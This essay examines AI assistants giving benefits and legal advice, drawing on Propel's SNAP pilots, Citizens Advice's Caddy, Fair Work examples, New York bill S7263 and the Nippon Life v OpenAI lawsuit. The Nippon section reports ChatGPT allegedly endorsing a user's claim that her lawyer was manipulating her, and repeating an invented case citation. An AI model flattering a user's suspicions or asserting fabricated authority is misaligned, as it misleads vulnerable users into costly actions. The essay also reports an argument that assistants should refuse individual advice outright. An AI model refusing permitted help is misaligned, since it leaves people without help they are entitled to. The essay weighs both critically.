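Propel makes an app that more than five million American households use to check their SNAP balance. Propel can detect when an expected payment doesn't arrive, and it has tested two ways to respond. In the first test, about 1,300 people in California used an online form that helped them find the likely cause and the smallest action that would fix it. AI wrote the form's code, but staff edited the form before anyone used it. In the second test, about 1,000 people across the country used a chat assistant in spring 2025 that combined a language model with a detailed written guide. If the assistant detected that it couldn't help, it passed the case to Propel's staff, who contacted the user directly.

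Guarino, who worked on the tests, reports that 53% of the people offered the chat tool used it. Both tests had a randomised control group, and in both, the people who got help received their next payment sooner and were more likely to have their benefits restored in the same month. Guarino calls the improvements "modest but meaningful" but doesn't give their size or the number of cases that went to staff. Escalation also depended on the assistant detecting its own failure, so people who got a confident wrong answer would not have been referred to staff.

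In May 2026 Propel tried the human part alone. It referred hundreds of Colorado users to state resources, and a former SNAP administrator called seven households whose payments had stopped. Propel's *A bridge to restoring benefits* describes a disabled grandmother in Denver who had mailed her renewal before the deadline. The county never recorded receiving it and closed her case without notice. Each household got a fifteen-minute call and, the same day, a grocery gift card worth $50 or half the missing monthly benefit, whichever was larger. All seven got their benefits back two to three weeks after the call.

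Seven successes without a control group prove little, and Propel acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the effect of the call from that of the gift card. Its follow-up on people who only clicked through to the state's contact details may be more useful. The share of them who got their benefits back would show whether a referral, which many assistants rely on, works nearly as well as a guided call or hardly works at all.

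At Citizens Advice, a network of British advice charities, clients never deal directly with the AI assistant, Caddy. An adviser types in a client's question, and Caddy searches two trusted websites and drafts a reply with links. A supervisor approves, edits or rejects the draft before the adviser explains it to the client. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes this process and a pilot in six local offices.

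The Caddy pilot covered more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Supervisors passed 80% of the drafts without changes, and approved answers usually came back within four minutes, compared with ten before. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident giving advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. *Caddy*, an official summary by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and its partners, reports the last result as advisers being more likely "to resolve client issues", which is a stronger claim. Advisers can feel confident about wrong advice, and a busy supervisor can approve it.

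Still, one draft in five wasn't good enough to pass on unchanged, and a public chatbot would have sent those drafts to clients. Vague questions caused some of the failures, and two websites didn't cover every specialised debt or benefits case. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is using a harder measure to test a housing advice chatbot. It is checking whether fewer of the chatbot's users reach the point where a council owes them help with homelessness.

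### What a referral is worth

Caddy was created to ease a shortage of supervisors. Citizens Advice helped 2.8 million people in 2024, and Stanford Law School reports that trainees were waiting for supervisors while clients waited for trainees. Requiring a supervisor to approve every draft preserves some of that delay. Some advisers have asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice is exploring this for experienced staff.

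Australia's Workplace Advice Service relies on around 90 law firms, legal centres and other partners, according to the government guide *Get free legal help for a workplace issue*. Fair Work Commission staff pass on each request, and a partner checks for conflicts of interest before accepting it and arranging up to an hour of advice. This is a proper transfer, but the service sometimes has no appointments. Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* reports that the Commission received 44,075 applications of all kinds in 2024–25, up from a little over 30,000 a year before AI became common. That is about 490 for each partner, though many applicants won't need or qualify for the service. The 2025–26 total had already passed 44,000 by June 2026, according to Shannon and Rothfield's *Drowning in dismissal claims* (2026).

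People who get advice can gain a lot from it. A study of British agencies, summarised in Legal Futures' *Clients recover £10.40 for every £1 invested in free legal advice*, estimated that clients with consumer problems recovered £2,000 each on average. But a referral won't bring these gains if the user can't get an appointment in time. If an assistant can't find out how long the wait is, it should name a second place to try and the date when the user should stop waiting for the first.

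### A complete answer

Take the dismissed worker whose deadline is 22 June. Suppose she started work on 28 November at an Australian supermarket with 200 staff. Her manager spoke to her on 25 May, and her last day was 1 June. On 3 June she asks an assistant whether she can claim unfair dismissal. It could reply:

> You probably can't claim unfair dismissal, because you were three days short of six months when your manager gave you notice on 25 May. Section 383 of the Fair Work Act counts the six months "ending at the earlier of" the time you get notice and the moment just before the dismissal, so your last day, 1 June, isn't the date that counts. You may qualify if your manager didn't clearly tell you on 25 May that your job was ending and you first got definite notice on or after 28 May. What exactly did your manager say or write? A separate "general protections" claim has no minimum service,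 but it applies only if your employer dismissed you for a prohibited reason, such as complaining about your pay. The last day to lodge either claim is 22 June. I suggest contacting your union today or, if you aren't in one, asking the Fair Work Commission's Workplace Advice Service for a free appointment with a lawyer. Asking for help doesn't start a claim. If you haven't had advice by 18 June, you'll need to decide then whether to file anyway. You can send them this: "Started 28 November. Manager spoke to me 25 May. Last day 1 June. 200 staff. Deadline 22 June. Did the conversation on 25 May count as notice?"

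The conclusion comes first because she needs it most, and "probably" refers to one fact she can check. The rule is fairly certain. HRD's *Fair work dismissal case turns on employment period calculation* describes a 2025 case in which the Commission rejected a claim from a worker who was two days short of the required employment period when he got notice. But people argue about what counts as notice. Mondaq's *Is your notice of termination effective?* describes a recruit firefighter whose employer sent one letter in May and another in November ending his job immediately. A commissioner rejected the employer's objection that he hadn't served long enough, and the employer appealed.

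The answer cites the Act because other sources can be wrong. For example, McKays Solicitors' *The most effective and misunderstood tool for employers*, on the law firm's website, states that a worker who gets notice before six months but leaves afterwards can claim. The Aldi worker made the same mistake. The paragraph on general protections is deliberately narrow, since the Commission's research found AI steering people towards those claims merely because they couldn't claim unfair dismissal. General protections claims are also harder to run, as Red Union's *General protections dismissal* points out, and go to court if conciliation fails.

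A caseworker asking about the same woman needs a different answer:

> On these dates, she is three days short of the minimum employment period for unfair dismissal. Under section 383 of the Fair Work Act, that period ends when she was given notice or immediately before the dismissal, whichever came first. Some law firm pages wrongly count to the last day worked. It is unclear whether the manager's words on 25 May amounted to notice, and any texts, emails or letters from that week would help settle this. A general protections claim has no minimum employment period but requires that she was dismissed for a prohibited reason. The last day to lodge either claim is 22 June.

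The caseworker is already the person who takes the case, so the answer should list the evidence to collect instead of a referral. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), about an AI helper for government staff, stresses that its users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers. The section number and the warning about other websites help the caseworker do this. If the documents leave the point unclear, the caseworker should take it to a supervisor or an employment lawyer.

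If the worker doesn't ask until 21 June, the order changes:

> Tomorrow is the last day to lodge, so it's best to decide today. If your manager clearly told you on 25 May that your job was ending, an unfair dismissal claim will almost certainly fail, so I wouldn't file one. If that is in real doubt, I suggest lodging Form F2 today through the Commission's website, with the true dates and either the A$92.70 fee or a waiver request. If you think your employer dismissed you for a prohibited reason, such as complaining about your pay, the form to use is F8 instead. I also suggest saving the confirmation, getting advice this week, and withdrawing promptly if you learn that the claim can't succeed.

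A referral would take too long to help her, so filing the claim comes before seeing an adviser. Whether she should file still depends on what the manager said, because a claim with almost no chance of success isn't worth even a small fee. The explanation of section 383 can wait until she has filed or decided not to.

Someone who hasn't lost a job and merely wonders how the rule works needs very little:

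> You need six months' service to claim unfair dismissal, or twelve if your employer has fewer than 15 staff. Your service counts up to the day you get notice, even if you keep working after that (section 383, Fair Work Act). If you're dismissed, you have 21 days to claim.

There is no case to hand over, so asking about dates or listing advisers would distract from the answer. The answer includes the rule for small employers because the assistant doesn't know where this person works, whereas the supermarket worker had said that her employer had 200 staff. The question seems to be idle curiosity, but the answer includes the sentence about 21 days because the person may need to act on it.

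## Whether an assistant should give individual advice on rights at all

An assistant that tells a dismissed worker she probably can't claim, because she was three days short of six months' service, is applying the law to her case. In the United States, someone without a law licence who did this for a stranger might be breaking the law. Some lawyers and legislators think assistants should leave such advice to licensed people. OpenAI defends ChatGPT in court as a tool for people who have no lawyer. Others would allow individual answers under certain conditions, such as the assistant making clear that it is a machine.

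Licensing laws restrict who may give advice, no matter how careful the adviser is, so they are separate from any duty of care. In this section, "duty of care" means a standard of conduct for the assistant.

### Laws against unauthorised practice

Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, explains that every American jurisdiction lets only licensed lawyers practise law, to protect the public from incompetent advice. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition of legal practice includes drafting court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. People may represent themselves, but Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that this exemption doesn't cover a friend who advises them.

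In 1841 an Illinois court rejected a document that an unlicensed agent had signed for someone else. It saw the licensing law as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the late 1800s companies were competing with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from selling legal services. The laws therefore protect lawyers' business as well as their clients. England and Wales have a much narrower rule. Anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, and only certain work, such as conducting litigation, requires authorisation.

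Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, argues that an AI system should refuse to give more than legal information, and that OpenAI "built a system with no such refusal architecture". Test results give this view some support, because assistants do worst on complicated cases, where a lawyer's judgement matters most. But the argument assumes that the user could otherwise see a lawyer.

### New York's bill S7263

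In April 2025, Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the best-known attempt to apply licensing rules to chatbots. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have made companies liable if their chatbots gave "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlawful for an unlicensed person to give. It covered law, medicine and many other professions, and would have let users sue for their losses.

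A company could not have escaped liability "merely by notifying consumers" that they were talking to a machine. In negligent misstatement, by contrast, a clear disclaimer can defeat a claim. The word "merely" left some doubt about whether a fuller warning, such as "this isn't legal advice and may be wrong", would have protected the company. The Business Council of New York State, the state's business lobby, objected in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* that a chatbot's owner would be liable even if the chatbot openly said it was not a lawyer.

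The bill's supporters gave different accounts of its purpose. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, quotes a statement that the bill "ensures professional advice is provided only by human professionals", but Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, wrote that chatbots could still give general information and advice if they didn't present it as coming from a licensed professional. The bill's text had no such exception, an omission that Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* criticizes. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the association's AI committee backed the bill but thought it unwise to regulate interior design and law in one statute. The committee wanted legislators to start with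 professions where bad advice most threatens health, safety or constitutional rights.

In May 2026 the sponsors narrowed the bill to match what Gonzalez had said. The version that the New York State Senate reprinted forbids a company to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a licensed practitioner. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a user who lost money could no longer sue under it. The sponsors kept the rule that an AI notice doesn't remove liability. A chatbot that called itself "Grace, your attorney" could break the law even with "AI" at the top of the screen. An assistant that answered a question about dismissal openly as an AI probably wouldn't break it.

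The bill has not passed. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S07263*) and was still there in late November (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S7263A*, 2025). Both houses passed a separate bill that would have made AI companies warn users about possible inaccuracies, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", which would have covered artistic work as well as factual answers (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). Users probably lost little by the veto, because general disclaimers have only a weak effect on what people do.

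### Nippon Life v OpenAI

A case in Chicago may show whether existing laws apply to assistants. Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), is a different company, and this history comes from its complaint against OpenAI. The insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in August 2019, then stopped paying in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She sued. The two sides settled on 2 January 2024, and she gave up all further claims in return for a payment. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring it again.

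The complaint then makes allegations about ChatGPT that no court has tested. A year after settling, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He disagreed and reminded her that she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly replied that he was, that he had dismissed her perspective, and that he was trying to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

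On 13 February 2025 the court refused Dela Torre's motion to reopen the lawsuit. The judge found the settlement valid and enforceable, and wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The ruling was not about ChatGPT's conduct.

She had meanwhile started a second lawsuit against other companies, and in March she added the insurer to it. Nippon counts 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the first case. In the second it counts 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. It alleges that ChatGPT helped draft all of them. One filing cited a decision called *Carr v Gateway*, but Nippon found no such case at the reference given. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT summarised the case and gave the same reference. This is fairly good evidence that the citation came from ChatGPT,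 but it doesn't show that ChatGPT persuaded her to sue.

Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 and made three claims:

- **Interference with a contract:** OpenAI knew of the settlement, through ChatGPT, and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it.
- **Abuse of process:** OpenAI helped her use the courts to punish the insurer instead of to win a legitimate claim.
- **Unlicensed practice of law:** ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence.

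The Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* puts Nippon's cost of responding to her filings at $300,000.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the lawsuit. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a person and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use a tool to do so, that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that the judge in her own case could deal with bad arguments. On the other two claims, it argued that software cannot have the knowledge and intention they require.

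Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and formed the necessary intention when it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew of the conversations because it monitors chats. Kalish reports that Nippon has cited OpenAI's account of a security incident, in which the company described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. When Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, the court had not decided whether the case could go ahead.

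Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting it both ways by describing ChatGPT as a great help with legal work and also as a mere predictor of words. Those descriptions are compatible, since a book of legal forms can be useful without understanding anything. But the claim that ChatGPT doesn't use "any degree of legal knowledge" is hard to accept when it can write a motion under the right federal rule. Pierga thinks a person who did what Nippon describes would probably have been practising law without a licence, because the advice was personal and Dela Torre could reasonably have relied on it.

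Nippon's case also has weaknesses. Kalish notes that it relies on a law written for unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 ban on companies seems to fit better. To prove interference, Nippon must show that OpenAI meant her to break the contract, and drafting what a user asks for is weak evidence of that. The insurer is also an odd party to enforce a rule meant to protect clients from bad advisers. If it wins, insurers and employers could use licensing laws to make assistants less likely to help their opponents, including people who signed settlements that really were unfair.

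The alleged reply about gaslighting matters more to the standard of conduct than the licence does. Dela Torre asked about her lawyer's tone, but her decision depended on whether the court could reopen the case. A careful assistant would have explained what the release meant before judging anyone's motives. If it doubted the lawyer's account, it could have suggested that she get a second opinion before firing him.

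### People who have no lawyer

For many people, the alternative to an assistant is no advice at all. Pierga reports that people without lawyers filed half of all new cases in the federal appeal courts in 2025. Some of them may have chosen to go without a lawyer, so the figure doesn't directly measure unmet need, but she also writes that many people can't afford legal help. Jonah Perlin, a law professor she interviewed, thinks that AI on balance gives people access to the legal system that they would not otherwise have. An estimated £24.1 billion in British benefits and discounts is unclaimed, so many other people probably never reach a court or an adviser.

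Some people have won with AI's help, including Greg Baker, a Macquarie University lecturer who was up against his employer's lawyers. His case shows what a capable user can do, but an academic is better placed than most people to check a legal argument, and it isn't clear how he would have done without AI.

Poor AI work doesn't necessarily mean the user has a poor case. In January 2026 a federal appeal court declined to punish a man it suspected of citing invented cases, and sent his case back to the lower court. But Pierga also reports that a Missouri court penalised one self-represented litigant $10,000 over an appeal that contained invented cases, and that another litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900. Perlin warns that AI can make an argument look convincing when its facts are wrong, and people without lawyers are the least likely to notice.

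AI advice also burdens the courts and the people on the other side. Two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of documents from self-represented litigants, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. AI-detection software makes mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain. The Fair Work Commission's 70% rise in workload is part of the same trend. In Britain, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that complaints to councils and other public bodies have become longer and more numerous, while staff have had no extra money to deal with them.

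A bigger workload isn't always bad. Suppose a tribunal used to receive 1,000 claims a year, of which 300 succeeded, and now receives 1,700. If 510 succeed, the success rate is unchanged and 210 more people have won something they were owed. If only 300 succeed, the extra 700 claims have only delayed everyone else. The first result would support OpenAI's argument about access to justice and the second would undermine it, but we can't tell which is happening from the growth figures alone.

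Even in the better case, the tribunal needs more staff. The companies that sell assistants don't pay for the extra staff, so it is reasonable to expect their products to discourage hopeless claims as well as help with good ones. An assistant that had told Dela Torre plainly how unlikely a judge was to reopen her case might have saved both sides a great deal.

### Conditions in the companies' own rules

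OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, published in January 2026, set out how the companies' models should behave. Neither document forbids answering legal questions. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec told models to help people understand their situation while being open about the limits of their knowledge, and to express more doubt when a mistake could do serious harm. Anthropic's constitution favours individual advice more openly. It says Claude should be frank, fit its advice to the person's circumstances and treat excessive caution as having real downsides, while keeping its confidence in line with the evidence and recognising the limits of its expertise.

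The companies' usage policies, which bind their customers, are stricter. OpenAI's policy, as changed on 29 October 2025, allows advice that requires a licence only if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Nippon's complaint describes the change more broadly, as a ban on using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. The restriction seems to concern people who use the model to advise others, since a worker who asks about her own dismissal isn't advising anyone. Anthropic's policy likewise requires a qualified professional to review legal advice that a business gives consumers with Claude's help.

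This means an advice charity that builds a tool for dismissed workers on a company's model may need a lawyer to review each answer, while a worker who uses that company's own chatbot can get a similar answer without review. The charity's tool may well be safer, because it can be limited to one country's law and tested on typical cases. Professional review is valuable, but the need for it should depend on how much a mistake could harm the user, whoever runs the assistant.

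A model also may not follow the instructions in a document. The models Wang and colleagues tested kept answering almost everything, however high the penalty for a mistake. The experiment didn't test either document, but it gives some reason to doubt that asking a model to take more care when the stakes are high will be enough.

The Business Council proposed simpler conditions for New York, which would protect a company from liability if its assistant identifies itself as AI, doesn't claim a licence and directs users to a professional for definitive advice. These conditions would prevent some fraud, and courts could apply them easily. But ChatGPT met at least the last of them when it told Branden Deysel to see a lawyer, and his claim was still hopeless. Legislators who protect companies from liability should require something that helps the user more, such as having the assistant ask about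 deadlines.

### When the user asks only for the rule

All of these positions depend to some extent on the distinction between information and advice. Suppose a woman writes to an assistant on 7 January 2025. A federal court dismissed her case on 24 January 2024 after a settlement, and she believes her lawyer pressured her into signing it. She adds, "I don't want advice. Just tell me what the rule on reopening a case says."

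Quoting a rule can amount to individual advice, even if everyone who asked about that rule would get the same words. The assistant could quote Federal Rule 60(b)(3), which lets a court reopen a case because of fraud, misrepresentation or "misconduct by an opposing party". It would be choosing that part of the rule because of what the user had written, and she will immediately apply it to herself. She may see "misconduct", think of her own lawyer rather than the opposing party, and start drafting a motion.

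Her lawyer was not an opposing party, so this ground probably doesn't fit her complaint. According to Nippon, the motion that ChatGPT drafted for Dela Torre relied on this same ground to complain about her own former lawyers. The full text of the rule was no protection if nobody noticed its last three words. A better answer would be:

> Rule 60(b)(3) covers fraud, misrepresentation or "misconduct by an opposing party". Your own lawyer isn't an opposing party, so what you describe probably doesn't fit unless the other side was involved too. Rule 60(b) has other grounds, but judges rarely reopen a case that both sides settled. You would have to file under Rule 60(b)(3) by 24 January.

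The second sentence is advice by almost any definition, and it is the most likely to keep her from filing a pointless motion. She gets the rule she asked for first and can ignore the rest. Omitting the rest would keep the assistant within the limit Kahana draws, but it would make her more likely to make a mistake.

There is a reasonable argument for giving only the rule. An assistant that applies the law can misunderstand the facts, and she may trust its conclusion more than her own reading. If the insurer had joined in the pressure, for example, it would be wrong to say flatly that the ground doesn't apply. The assistant can reduce this risk by naming the fact that would change its answer. When it can't identify that fact, it should give the rule, admit that it doesn't know how a court would apply it, and help her find someone who does.

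The line is also difficult to enforce. Pierga notes that general information and personal advice begin to blur once an assistant answers a question about a particular case. New York's amended bill avoids this problem because a court would decide only whether a chatbot posed as a licensed practitioner. That is a sensible minimum, since a chatbot posing as a lawyer benefits nobody. But the bill would do little about bad advice from an assistant that is open about being an assistant, and Nippon's allegations don't depend on ChatGPT having claimed to be a lawyer.

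### Evidence that could change minds

Supporters of licensing are right that a fluent answer can mislead someone who can't check it, and that users often have nobody to hold responsible. Their case for a ban would be much weaker if people given individual answers kept more of their rights than people given only general information. The comparison would have to include complicated cases, because success on simple ones wouldn't address their main concern.

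OpenAI is right that a ban would take help away from people who can't get it elsewhere. It should be less confident in its access-to-justice argument if most of the additional claims fail, or if many users drop competent lawyers because an assistant encouraged them to. Allowing advice on conditions is the most practical position, but its supporters need to show that each condition changes what users do. For example, telling users to "consult a professional" protects only the company if people who read it do no better than people who don't.

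An advice charity could test much of this by giving people with similar disputes either general information, an individual answer, or an individual answer from an assistant that first asks about missing facts and deadlines. Six months later it could count the deadlines they met, the money they recovered and the hopeless claims they filed. The Fair Work Commission could start sooner, because it has required people to disclose AI use in their documents since October 2026 and can compare the outcomes of claims that disclose it with the outcomes of the rest. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, and some won't disclose it, but even a rough comparison would show whether the extra claims are mostly good ones.
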